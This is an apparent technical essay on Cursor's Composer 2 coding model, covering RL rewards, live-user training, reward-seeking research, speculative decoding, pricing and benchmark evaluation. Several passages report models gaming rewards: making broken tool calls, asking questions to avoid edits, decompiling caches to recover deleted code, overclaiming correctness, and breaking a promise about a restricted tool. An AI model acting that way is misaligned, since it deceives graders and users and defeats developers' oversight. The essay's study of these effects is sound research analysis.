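During RL, Cursor watched for unwanted habits and occasionally added a reward to counter one. In the two examples it gives, the model began leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments and using the terminal for everything instead of its other tools. Cursor doesn't explain either habit, so the explanations that follow are inferences from the reward.

Written reasoning helps a model because every later token can draw on it, and this works as well in a comment as in the thinking before an action. Comments are part of tool calls, so if tool-call tokens count for less in $x$ than thinking tokens do, the model is penalised less for reasoning in comments. Comments also stay in the file when the model summarises its context, so they can serve as notes. A scorer for coding style may also have favoured code with many comments. But a comment that records the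 model's doubts about a date calculation is clutter for the programmer.

Using only the terminal could increase the model's reward because one command can search for a string, open the matching files and replace some text. With dedicated tools, the same work takes several calls and perhaps several turns. Cursor also checked some tools' inputs more strictly in training than in the product, so the model could make more kinds of penalised mistakes with them. But a terminal command can't replace semantic search, and a user may find a long command harder to check than an ordinary edit.

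A habit can spread without contributing anything to success, as long as it occurs more often in successful attempts. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) measures such effects with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ be the score of an output for some trait, and let $\omega$ be the output's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. Over outputs from the old model, $\omega$ averages 1, so the change in the average trait score is

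$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Suppose half of all attempts succeed, and an update makes each success 10 per cent more likely and each failure 10 per cent less likely. If 40 per cent of the successes and 20 per cent of the failures contain long comments, the update raises the share of attempts with long comments from 30 to 31 per cent. This can happen even if the comments didn't help, because the model might just write more of them on attempts where it also reasons more carefully.

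A large enough penalty for long comments reverses this effect directly. Such a penalty works well when someone has noticed the habit and a scorer can recognise it, but less well when the original incentive remains. If reasoning is still penalised less outside the model's thinking, the model may move it from comments to temporary files, and Cursor would need another penalty. Counting every token equally, wherever the model writes it, would remove that incentive.

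Added rewards can also create new loopholes. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a model that splits code into artificially small functions to score better on a measure of complexity, even though this makes the code harder to read.

Some habits are hard to notice. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested language models in four controlled environments, where they learned shortcuts such as overclaiming that their answers were correct or changing an exposed score field. In some cases, the normal performance score held steady or improved while the shortcut became more common. Some shortcuts also spread through further training or became harder to remove. A rising reward curve is therefore poor evidence that nothing has gone wrong, and developers have to read the model's attempts.

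Other loopholes are in the task itself, and rewarding good conduct does little to close them. To train Composer 2.5, Cursor deleted features from working codebases and had the model rebuild them until the existing tests passed. According to the website Random Chaos, the model recovered information about the deleted code by reverse-engineering a Python type checker's caches and decompiling Java bytecode. Removing the leftover files from the environment would be more reliable than penalizing the model for looking at them.

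Cursor's listed rewards all concern particular habits. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI studied a broader approach that uses RL to reward traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk in realistic situations from health, science and education. They asked whether good conduct carries over to situations not covered in training.

### Learning from live users

Cursor can't write a rule for everything that annoys a programmer, so it also trains on how real programmers react. It calls this real-time RL and used it first for Tab, its model for completing code. Jackson and colleagues published their account of using it for Composer on 26 March 2026, a week after Composer 2's release. They describe a cycle of about five hours:

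1. Cursor serves a version of the model to users and collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
2. Its software turns the users' reactions into rewards.
3. The trainer updates all the weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its tests, including CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

Because the cycle is short, the data come from the current model or one very close to it, which avoids most of the problems of training on data from older weights. The signal is still noisy, and Cursor needs large batches to make progress. One likely reason is that a live request normally gets only one attempt, so the trainer can't compare it with other attempts at the same task.

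Cursor measured gains on live users with Composer 1.5, such as edits that stayed in users' code slightly more often, but has published no such results for Composer 2. Composer 2 started from a different model, so it can't have inherited the weights from that test, though Cursor may have reused what it learned about designing rewards. Cursor may also have applied the method to Composer 2 after the release.

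Composer learned at least two ways to game the live signal. One was to make deliberately broken tool calls, which Cursor at first left out of the training data. The other was to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, since part of the reward came from the model's edits and code it didn't write couldn't count against it. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if this had continued, but Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. It hasn't described the change.

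Questions are harder to deal with than broken calls, because a question is sometimes the right response. Let a good edit be worth 1, a bad edit −1 and a question $-c$. If the model has a probability $p$ of making a good edit, asking pays when

$$2p - 1 < -c \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{1-c}{2}$$

If asking a question carries no penalty, the model should ask whenever an edit is more likely to be bad than good. With a penalty of 0.5, it should ask only when $p$ is below a quarter. With a penalty of 1, which is in effect how Cursor treated broken calls, asking is never better than guessing, so the model has to guess even when the request is hopelessly vague. The right penalty depends on how much an interruption annoys a user compared with a bad edit, which surely differs between users.

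Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training because real users are trying to get something done and will object, whereas in a simulation a cheating model just gets a higher score. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a model that earns more of it must be better. The argument depends entirely on that condition, which didn't hold in the case of the clarifying questions. Users can also approve of bad work. Cursor usually gets its feedback within an hour of an edit, but the shop's customers might not notice a wrong due date on their invoices for weeks, and until then the faulty edit would count as one that survived.

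Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer jobs, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. It is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which could help with coding style because one company's good practice may break another's rules.

### Reward-seeking

A model can game a reward without representing the grader. For example, broken tool calls could become more common just because attempts with them scored better than honest failures. Researchers use the term "reward-seeking" for a more general behaviour, in which a model forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them. Such a model behaves well only as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

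Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed a test for this at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents describe a grader that prefers one coding style, such as list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python), and users who prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences are the other way round. The measure is

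$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{users prefer } f)$$

where $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the model writes code in style $f$. If one copy uses list comprehensions 80 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. Using two opposite sets of documents matters because documents about list comprehensions might make any model use more of them.

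Højmark and colleagues applied the test to several versions of OpenAI's o3 from one RL run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during the run, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

They also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but can't finish the job without it. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9 per cent of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The late version had broken the promise at about the higher rate before it saw any documents, so the documents about finishing the task didn't teach it to cheat, but those about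 honesty made it cheat much less.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, includes a result for Kimi K2.5, the base of Composer 2. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models to cheat on tests. This training raised the gap from 33 to 86 points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The gap moved far less in Kimi K2.5, but Redwood had already judged that this model learned the cheating less strongly, so the comparison doesn't show that Kimi K2.5 resists reward-seeking. Cursor also trained Kimi K2.5 with quite different rewards.

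The trend in o3 may not hold for all models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. The effect may depend on the model, the amount of RL or the kind of tasks.

Theoretical work suggests that training on more varied tasks can favor reward-seeking. Working out what the grader rewards can help in every environment, whereas a trick that works in one is useless in the next. *Physics of RL* presents a small mathematical model of this idea, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if there are enough different environments. The result assumes that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and transfers between environments at least as well as ordinary skills do. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL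 Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues present a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They want researchers to use measurements to test and compare the mostly qualitative arguments made so far about such changes.

It isn't clear what the argument about variety implies for Composer 2. Cursor never repeated a prompt and drew on many kinds of task, which favours general strategies over memorised tricks. But skill at programming is a general strategy too, and all the tasks used one company's harness. If Cursor used the same scorers for style and communication on most tasks, learning what those scorers rewarded would have raised the model's score on most of those tasks.

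The length penalty is a further complication, and *Physics of RL* explicitly leaves such penalties out. The penalty should discourage long reasoning about a grader. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down, so the penalty might remove the visible reasoning and leave the behaviour.

They also explain why reward-seeking may be hard to train away. A model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards gets the same reward as one that does the right thing for its own sake, so training doesn't favour either one. This applies to Cursor's added rewards. For example, when Cursor penalised long comments, the model could have learned to write readable code, or only that this scorer penalises long comments. These lessons would lead to different behaviour in a project whose rules require long comments.

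Cursor hasn't published a test of reward-seeking on any version of Composer. The closest evidence is Cassano's remark to Sequoia Capital that the model sometimes recognises a fake environment and tries tricks there, but he gave no figures. Cursor also hasn't reported how often the two bad habits occurred before and after it added rewards against them, or how Composer 2 would behave without its auxiliary rewards. The contrastive test would need little adaptation because it already uses coding styles. Cursor could run it on the versions of Composer 2 from before and after RL, but outsiders would need access to the weights.

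## Serving the model quickly: Composer 2 Fast

How long a programmer waits depends on how much text the model writes and how fast the servers produce it. The length penalty discourages long output. To increase speed, Cursor also sells a faster version, Composer 2 Fast. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), it has "the same intelligence" as Composer 2 but costs three times as much: $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens, compared with $0.50 and $2.50.

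Both versions cost less than Composer 1.5, which VentureBeat lists at $3.50 for input and $17.50 for output. The standard version is 86 per cent cheaper, and Fast is 57 per cent cheaper. The first Composer cost $1.25 for input and $10 for output, according to Tessl, so Fast costs less than that model for output but slightly more for input.

Cursor made Fast the default. Its documentation describes Fast as the version for interactive sessions and the standard version as better optimised for cost per token. An update to the editor later merged the two entries in the model menu, and some customers thought the cheaper standard version had been removed. When dmschlot asked about this on Cursor's forum, in *Where did Composer 2 non-fast go?*, the reply explained that Fast was now a switch, on by default, behind an edit button that appears when the user hovers over the model's name. Customers on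 team and enterprise plans pay the token prices directly, so they pay more if they don't notice that Fast is on.

### What a session costs

Fast doesn't usually triple the bill, because most of an agent's input is text that the servers have already processed. The harness resends the whole record every turn, and the inference engine can reuse its key-value cache for the old part. Cursor charges less for these cached tokens, at $0.20 per million for Composer 2 and $0.35 for both Composer 2 Fast and Composer 1.5.

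Suppose a session takes 50 turns with an average context of about 25,000 tokens. The harness sends about 1.26 million tokens in total, perhaps 60,000 of them new, and the model generates 16,000.

| | Composer 1.5 | Composer 2 | Composer 2 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million cached tokens | $0.42 | $0.24 | $0.42 |
| 60,000 new input tokens | $0.21 | $0.03 | $0.09 |
| 16,000 output tokens | $0.28 | $0.04 | $0.12 |
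| Total | $0.91 | $0.31 | $0.63 |

In this example, Fast costs about twice as much as the standard version. Composer 2 costs 66 per cent less than Composer 1.5, and Fast costs 31 per cent less. Both savings are smaller than you would expect from the list prices.

A month of personal usage data in *Cursor Composer 2* (Toyama, 2026) roughly fits this. The average request cost $0.19 on the standard version (73 requests) and $0.32 on Fast (25 requests). The tasks weren't the same, so the ratio of 1.7 is only a rough check. Toyama also describes a fault in late March and early April 2026 that made Cursor bill every input token on the standard version as new. Users found that switching to Fast, where caching still worked, lowered their bills. This matches the example, where the standard version would cost $0.67 without caching, slightly more than Fast.

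### Drafting several tokens and checking them together

A language model normally writes one token per pass, but it can compute the probabilities at every position in existing text in a single pass. Moving weights from memory to the processors often takes up much of a pass's time, so processing four tokens in one pass may take little longer than processing one.

Speculative decoding takes advantage of this. A small, quick predictor guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks the guesses together. In the shop example, suppose the model is repairing the comparison in the export and has just written `order.time <`. With three drafted tokens, the process goes like this:

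1. The predictor drafts `month`, `_end` and `:`.
2. The main model processes the newest token and all three drafts in one pass. This gives its own probabilities for each drafted position, and for the position after them.
3. The inference engine compares the drafts with those probabilities, from left to right. It accepts `month` and `_end` but rejects the colon.
4. The engine draws a replacement for the rejected token, here `+`, because the repair needs `month_end + one_day`. It throws away any drafts after that point, and the predictor starts again from the `+`.

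One pass has produced three tokens. If the engine had accepted all three drafts, it would have drawn a fourth token from the probabilities for the last position. Every pass produces at least one token.

Suppose the engine accepts each draft with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The pass always yields one token. It yields a second with probability 0.8, a third with probability $0.8^2$ and a fourth with probability $0.8^3$, so the average is

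$$1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + 0.8^3 = \frac{1-0.8^4}{0.2} \approx 2.95$$

The formula for $k$ drafts and an acceptance rate $\alpha$ is $(1-\alpha^{k+1})/(1-\alpha)$:

| Acceptance rate | 1 draft | 3 drafts | 7 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.60 | 2.18 | 2.46 |
| 0.8 | 1.80 | 2.95 | 4.16 |
| 0.9 | 1.90 | 3.44 | 5.70 |

Long drafts help only when the predictor is very accurate. The gain in speed is also smaller than the number of tokens per pass, since drafting takes time. If drafting each token took 5 per cent as long as a pass of the main model, drafting three tokens would make generation about 2.6 times as fast, even with an average of 2.95 tokens per pass. Acceptances also aren't independent in practice, because code has predictable stretches, such as a closing bracket or a variable name that the model has just used, followed by points where the next token is harder to predict.

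In a mixture-of-experts model, checking several tokens at once can mean reading more weights, because different tokens may use different experts. In Kimi K2.5, each token uses eight of the 384 routed experts in a layer. If the router chose at random, four tokens would use about 31, so for a single user the checking pass would read almost four times as many expert weights as a pass for one token. With 200 users on the same hardware, one token from each would already use about 378 experts, so the drafts would add very little reading. They would still add arithmetic, which slows down every user when the machine is fully loaded.

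Cursor had used speculative decoding before Composer. Fireworks AI describes a system for Cursor's code-editing features that used it to reach 1,000 tokens per second. The technique works well for editing because most of a file usually stays the same, so the old version can supply the drafts.

### Why the drafts don't change the output

A weaker predictor doesn't make the text worse if the engine uses the right rule for accepting drafts. Let $p(x)$ be the main model's probability for token $x$, and $q(x)$ the predictor's. The engine accepts a drafted $x$ with probability $\min(1, p(x)/q(x))$. After a rejection, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to $\max(0, p(x)-q(x))$, which favours tokens to which the predictor assigned too low a probability.

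The overall acceptance rate is $\alpha = \sum_x \min(p(x), q(x))$, and the chance of a rejection is $1-\alpha$, which is also the sum of $\max(0, p(x)-q(x))$ over all tokens. The probability that the engine outputs $x$ is therefore

$$\underbrace{\min(p(x),q(x))}_{\text{accepted draft}} + \underbrace{(1-\alpha)\cdot\frac{\max(0,\,p(x)-q(x))}{1-\alpha}}_{\text{replacement}} = p(x)$$

Suppose the predictor gives the colon a probability of 0.7 and the plus sign 0.3, while the main model gives each 0.5. The engine accepts every drafted plus sign but only five in seven drafted colons, so it outputs a colon with probability 0.7 × 5/7 = 0.5. In the remaining 20 per cent of cases it rejects a colon and writes a plus sign instead, which raises the plus sign's probability to 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The same holds at every position, so any text is as likely as it would be from the main model alone.

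The proof assumes exact arithmetic. Processing four tokens in one pass can change the order of additions and therefore the rounding, as also happened between the trainer and the inference engine. Some systems also use a looser rule that accepts more drafted tokens but changes the output. Cursor hasn't published its rule.

### Training the predictor

Cursor's predictor is a set of extra layers attached to the main model, called multi-token prediction (MTP) layers. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor trained them from scratch on the same data mix as the main model. It used self-distillation, in which the layers learn to match the main model's full probability distribution over tokens at each position, rather than just the token that came next in the training text.

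This target makes sense because the acceptance rate depends only on the overlap between $p$ and $q$, so the predictor should imitate the main model even where the main model is wrong. The full distribution also carries more information per position. Where the text continues with a colon, it gives the layers only that token, whereas the main model's output gives a probability for the colon, the plus sign and every other token. The reason Cursor gives is that self-distillation made the layers learn faster.

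Cursor first trained the layers on a checkpoint from the middle of the continued pretraining run. It then trained them jointly with the main model during the last two phases, on long sequences and on worked examples. Cursor's only stated reason for using a mid-run checkpoint was to ensure that the process generalises. This probably means that the layers had to keep working as the main model's weights changed.

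The weights changed again in RL, and Cursor doesn't say whether it kept training the MTP layers during that phase. If it didn't, their drafts would still have been based on the model from before RL. If the acceptance rate fell from 0.8 to 0.6, for example, three drafts would yield 2.18 tokens instead of 2.95. Under the exact rule, that would slow generation but not reduce quality. Cursor gives no acceptance rate, number of drafts or measured speed-up.

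### Why faster service costs more

A server can also speed up the same model by serving fewer users at once. In each pass, it reads the weights from memory once for all its users, but every additional user makes the pass a little longer.

In an invented example, a pass takes 10 milliseconds plus 0.1 for each user, without speculative decoding:

| Users served together | Time per pass | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
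|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 ms | 83 | 1,667 |
| 200 | 30 ms | 33 | 6,667 |

The smaller group gets its text 2.5 times as fast, but the same hardware produces a quarter as many tokens, so each token costs four times as much to make. Fireworks AI reports the same fourfold difference in a real case: on eight GPUs, the open-weight model Llama 70B can cost a quarter as much per token when set up for high volume rather than for fast single requests. Fireworks sells this kind of tuning, so this may be a favourable example.

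Other companies also charge much more for speed. In February 2026, Willison described a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times as fast, with long-context prices six times the standard ones. Cursor's *Models & Pricing* lists a fast mode for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 that is 15 per cent faster at double the price.

Cursor's launch post, documentation and technical report don't explain why Composer 2 Fast is faster, and the report doesn't mention the Fast version at all. The report describes the MTP layers as a way to serve the model faster in production, which could apply to both versions. Toyama writes that Fast gets priority on high-end GPUs, but cites no source. Fast could use smaller groups of users, better chips, longer drafts, or some combination of these.

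### How fast is it?

Cursor's launch post includes a chart comparing Fast with other companies' models on speed and price. The speeds, in tokens per second, come from a snapshot of Cursor's traffic on 18 March 2026. Cursor adjusted them because Anthropic's tokens are about 15 per cent smaller than those of Composer and the GPT models. An Anthropic model that writes 100 tokens a second therefore produces about as much text as Composer does at 85. Cursor scaled output prices by the same 15 per cent and concluded that Fast costs less than other fast models.

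The adjustment is fair, but the snapshot is weak evidence about speed in ordinary use. It covers only the day before the release, when Composer 2 probably had few users and lightly loaded servers. Cursor warns that speeds vary with providers' capacity.

Tokens per second also leave out the time an agent spends running tests and waiting for other tools. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures the whole run, including tool calls and shell commands as well as the model's own work, as its *Coding Agent Benchmarks* explains. Its published comparison of the two speeds is for Composer 2.5. *Cursor’s Composer 2.5* (2026) reports that Fast averaged 6.7 minutes per task at a cost of $0.44, while the standard version averaged 9.3 minutes at $0.07.

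The gain in writing speed could be much larger than that 28 per cent saving in time. For example, if Fast wrote text twice as quickly, the standard version must have spent 5.2 of its 9.3 minutes writing and the rest on things that a faster model could not shorten.

Maple (2026) found a similar difference in *We ran Composer 2.5 and 2.5 Fast across 11 skills*, with Fast 32 per cent quicker. Three language models acting as judges also scored Fast slightly higher, which is probably chance if both versions run the same model. Cursor's price list has Composer 2.5 Fast at $3 and $15, six times the standard price and twice what Composer 2 Fast cost, so Maple is wrong that the two versions cost the same.

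The sixfold difference in Artificial Analysis' costs is larger than expected with caching. At the prices Cursor listed in November 2026, the 50-turn session above would cost about 3.3 times as much on Composer 2.5 Fast as on the standard version. Cursor may have charged more for cached tokens in May, or the test may have used the cache less.

Even at the measured costs, Fast saved 2.6 minutes for 37 cents, or about $8.50 per hour of waiting avoided. That is cheap when a programmer is watching the agent, but wasted on a job that runs overnight.

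## Testing whether the training worked

Cursor tested Composer 2 on its private benchmark, CursorBench, and on two public ones, SWE-bench Multilingual and Terminal-Bench 2.0. The model scored well above earlier Composer models on all three. It is less clear how much of the gain would hold on other people's tasks or in other people's software.

### Tasks from Cursor's own engineers

CursorBench consists of requests that Cursor's engineers made to coding agents during their work. Rush, who posts on the forum Hacker News as srush, explained that for an early version, engineers recorded the questions they asked models and the resulting code changes, and Cursor cleaned up the pairs. By March 2026, Cursor was using a tool called Cursor Blame, which traces finished code back to the request that produced it, according to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?*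 (2026), an essay on the benchmark.

The tasks require large changes but come with short requests. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives a median of 181 changed lines per task, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual. The median request has 390 characters, while the medians for public benchmarks range from 1,185 to 3,055. Because short requests specify less, the agent has to work out more of what the user wants.

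In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Nate Schmidt, who runs Cursor's evaluations, describes an extreme case in which the request is just a stack trace (the list of function calls that were running when a program failed) followed by the word "fix". In another task, the user blames the wrong part of the program, and the agent has to notice.

The number of changed lines is a poor measure of difficulty, though. *Introducing FrontierCode*, from Cognition, which sells a rival coding agent, reports that the company's benchmark is harder for agents than another benchmark, DeepSWE, even though it involves smaller changes. One of the two CursorBench tasks that Cursor has published is hard for reasons unrelated to its length.

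### A bug that isn't in the source code

In this task, a program asks a service to score something and retries after an error, making up to three attempts in all. An engineer reports that the second and third attempts succeeded, but the program still ended with the message "failed after 3 attempts. Last error: [canceled] User aborted request". The engineer points the agent to 35 lines of code and some server logs, and asks for a fix.

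The lines look correct. At the start of each attempt, the program opens a timing record with `using`, a recent JavaScript feature that closes such a record automatically at the end of a block of code. Not every system can run this feature, so a build tool, esbuild 0.20.2, first translates it into older JavaScript. The bug is in the translation:

1. The translated code stores any error from an attempt in a variable. It then closes the timing record and throws the stored error again.
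2. The build tool declares that variable with `var`, so all three attempts share it, and nothing clears it between attempts.
3. Suppose that someone cancels the first attempt. The program stores the cancellation as an error and tries again.
4. The second attempt succeeds, but the variable still holds the old error, so the program throws it again. The same thing happens after the third attempt.

An agent that only reads the source file won't find the fault. The logs also contain warnings from unrelated services, which could mislead it. Once the agent understands the problem, it has several good ways to fix it. For example, it could move the loop body into a separate function, which would give each attempt fresh variables, or switch to a version of the build tool without the fault. Either fix could take only a few lines.

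In the other published task, the agent has to count how often a display bug occurs in 954 saved chat responses. The bug makes the text start again from the beginning with each update instead of continuing. The agent must write a program that finds these cases without including normal responses, and its count must be exact. This is closer to data analysis than to bug fixing. Cursor has added more such work to the benchmark as users have begun to delegate it.

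### Scoring and sample size

Many tasks have more than one good solution, so Cursor uses an agentic grader, a language model that examines and scores the agent's work. Cursor runs the whole set several times and reports the average score. It has not published the grader's instructions or how often the grader disagrees with a human reviewer.

It also hasn't published the number of tasks, which readers need in order to interpret small differences. Suppose model A solves a share $b$ of the tasks that model B fails, counted as a share of all tasks, and B solves a share $c$ that A fails. A's lead is $b-c$. With $n$ tasks and one run of each, its standard error is

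$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Composer 2 scored about 3 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on CursorBench. If Composer 2 alone solved 15% of the tasks and Opus alone solved 12%, Cursor would need about 1,200 tasks for that lead to be twice its standard error. Running each task several times would reduce this number somewhat, but wouldn't correct for an unrepresentative choice of tasks. Composer 2 led its base model, Kimi K2.5, by 25 points. If the corresponding shares were 30% and 5%, about 20 tasks would be enough. The improvement over the base model is therefore almost certainly real on this kind of task, but the order of the top few models may be due to chance.

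Cursor also has a set of smaller tests for the agent's conduct:

- Intent: how the model handles ambiguous requests.
- Instruction following: whether it obeys system prompts, users, project rules and skills.
- Eager editing: whether it leaves the code alone when the user only asked a question.
- Code quality: how good its code and comments are.
- Interruption: how it responds when a user breaks in with feedback.

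Cursor chose examples that bring out each behaviour and wrote scoring guidelines for them. The results could show whether the auxiliary rewards for style and communication worked, but the technical report doesn't include them.

### The two public benchmarks

The original SWE-bench contains 2,294 problems from 12 open-source projects (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). An agent receives a project's code and a bug report from GitHub, and hidden tests check its fix. SWE-bench Multilingual applies the same method to projects in several programming languages. Cursor added only the words "please solve this github issue" to each report, with no advice about running tests.

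Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. They range from installing software to the Doom problem that Composer solved in 170 turns. Cursor criticises the benchmark for including puzzles, such as finding chess moves, that few programmers would give a coding agent. Its maintainers also fixed faults in 28 of the tasks in a revised version in May 2026, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*. Cursor tested Composer 2 two months before those repairs.

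### The scores

Where the table gives two scores separated by a slash, the first usually comes from Cursor's harness, and the second is the one the model's developer reported. The exception is Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, where Cursor took the first score from the public leaderboard. That score was obtained in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
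|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 / 73.0 | 47.3 / 50.8 |
| Opus 4.6 (high effort) | 58.2 | 75.8 / 77.8 | 58.0 / 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | **63.9** | **76.8** / not reported | **66.5 / 75.1** |

The rise from 44.2 to 61.3 on CursorBench is a relative improvement of 39 per cent, not the 37 per cent given in Cursor's report. For the public benchmarks, the report uses the percent sign for differences in points, so its "7.8% improvement" over Composer 1.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual is a gain of 7.8 points, or about 12 per cent in relative terms.

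Among the ten models in the full results, Composer 2 got its best ranking on Cursor's own test, CursorBench, where it came second. It came fifth on SWE-bench Multilingual. On Terminal-Bench, it came third by the first set of figures and fifth by the developers' own figures.

GPT-5.4 scored 66.5 on Terminal-Bench in Cursor's harness, but OpenAI's safety filters blocked five of the tasks and Cursor counted those as failures. Excluding them would raise the score to about 70.5, which would close roughly half the gap between Cursor's figure and OpenAI's.

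### How the harness changes the verdict

By Cursor's measurements, the training raised Kimi K2.5's score on SWE-bench Multilingual by 8.6 points. The gain is only 0.7 points over the score Moonshot reported for Kimi K2.5. On Terminal-Bench, the gain is 14.4 points over Cursor's measurement of Kimi K2.5 and 10.9 points over Moonshot's.

The larger figures are more relevant to Cursor's customers, who would have to use either model in Cursor's software. The smaller figures are a better measure of general programming skill, because they compare each model in a setup chosen by its own developer. By the smaller figures, Composer 2 was hardly better than its base model at fixing bugs from GitHub, but clearly better at terminal work. Cursor also calls the two models similar on SWE-bench Multilingual, even though it measured a gap of almost nine points in its own run.

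Both comparisons are imperfect. Moonshot may have used different prompts, time limits or numbers of attempts, and no one has published a test of Composer 2 in Moonshot's setup. Cursor's harness also doesn't always lower other models' scores. GLM-5 scored 59.6 on Terminal-Bench in Cursor's harness, higher than the 56.2 its developer reported.

The harness can affect a model's score. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University ran Claude Opus 4.5 in two harnesses, and it scored 42 per cent in one and 78 per cent in the other, according to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* That gap is larger than the one between Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 on CursorBench.

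One remedy is to run every model in the same simple harness. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety gave all models a plain command line and no special tools. This prevents a developer from tuning the harness to its own model. But it would take away the semantic search and editing tools that Composer 2 learned to use, so the result would be a poor measure of the product that Cursor sells.

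Cursor defends its method on similar grounds. It runs each benchmark task as the product would, because it wants to know how well the agent works for users. It also adjusts its harness for competitors' models. According to LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026), Cursor credited part of a later score for Anthropic's Fable 5.2 to a better prompt and harness. But prompt adjustments can't give another model the practice Composer had in that harness.

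### A private test from the seller

Nobody outside Cursor can check CursorBench. Cursor writes the tasks, runs the models and sells one of them, so it could choose tasks that favour its own product. When it launched the first Composer, it made checking even harder by publishing only the best score in each of several groups of models. For Composer 2, it named the models and gave each one's score.

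Rush replied on Hacker News that Cursor couldn't release the benchmark because the tasks use Cursor's internal code, and that Cursor would also like to see more benchmarks based on everyday work with agents. Cursor also has some reason to be honest. It sold its competitors' models alongside its own and used the benchmark to judge them, so a misleading test would have led it to worse decisions. Cursor's published results have consistently put some competitors' models ahead of Composer.

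Cursor's evaluations could also favour Composer unintentionally. Cursor considers code quality in both its training rewards and its evaluations. If the same grader, or one with similar instructions, scores both, Composer has been trained to meet the benchmark's particular grading criteria. Cursor hasn't said whether the two share a grader. The company also tracked CursorBench throughout the RL run. If it used those scores to choose settings or a checkpoint, the final score would be slightly too high, even if no benchmark task was in the training data.

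Cursor checks whether the benchmark reflects real use by comparing it with controlled experiments on live users, according to TestingCatalog's *Cursor debuts CursorBench-3 to evaluate coding agents*. This comparison is the right kind of evidence, but it also comes from Cursor, and a benchmark that matches the experiments well across many models could still favor one of them.

Such experiments should measure what users do as well as what they think. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, experienced developers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI, mostly in Cursor, but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. The models they used are now long out of date, and METR's larger follow-up found no clear slowdown, but the trial still shows that developers can misjudge how AI affects their speed.

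### Why not rely on public tests?

Anyone can check public tests, but models may have been trained on the answers. SWE-bench uses bug reports from open-source projects, and the developers' fixes are available online. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the official fixes from memory.

Contamination can also hide differences between models. Cursor points out that Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and GPT-5 scored 74.9, although the two were much further apart on Terminal-Bench. The essay on CursorBench also mentions that Opus 4.5 scored 80.9 per cent on Verified but 45.9 on the newer SWE-bench Pro. It attributes the gap to contamination, but Pro also has harder problems, so the gap doesn't measure how much the model had memorised.

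The same concern applies to Composer 2's score of 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Cursor hasn't described any step to remove the benchmark's projects from its training data.

Cursor's private tasks can still have this problem, despite its claim that they avoid it completely, because its own staff can let the code into the training data by mistake. This later happened with Grok 4.5, which SpaceX trained with Cursor. Cursor disclosed that an old copy of its codebase had ended up in the training data and given the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. There is no sign that this happened with Composer 2, but outsiders have to rely on what Cursor says.

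### Which part of the training helped?

In its report, Cursor treats the jump from Kimi K2.5's 36.0 to Composer 2's 61.3 as validation of its continued pretraining and RL. The jump shows that the whole process worked on these tasks, but not what each part contributed, because Cursor hasn't published a full-scale experiment that leaves one part out (an ablation).

Besides the small Qwen experiment, the earlier Composer models provide some evidence. Scaling up RL alone for Composer 1.5 raised the CursorBench score by 6.2 points, and Composer 2 added another 17.1. This suggests that more RL alone wouldn't have produced all of the second increase, but the new base model could explain as much of the difference as the continued pretraining.

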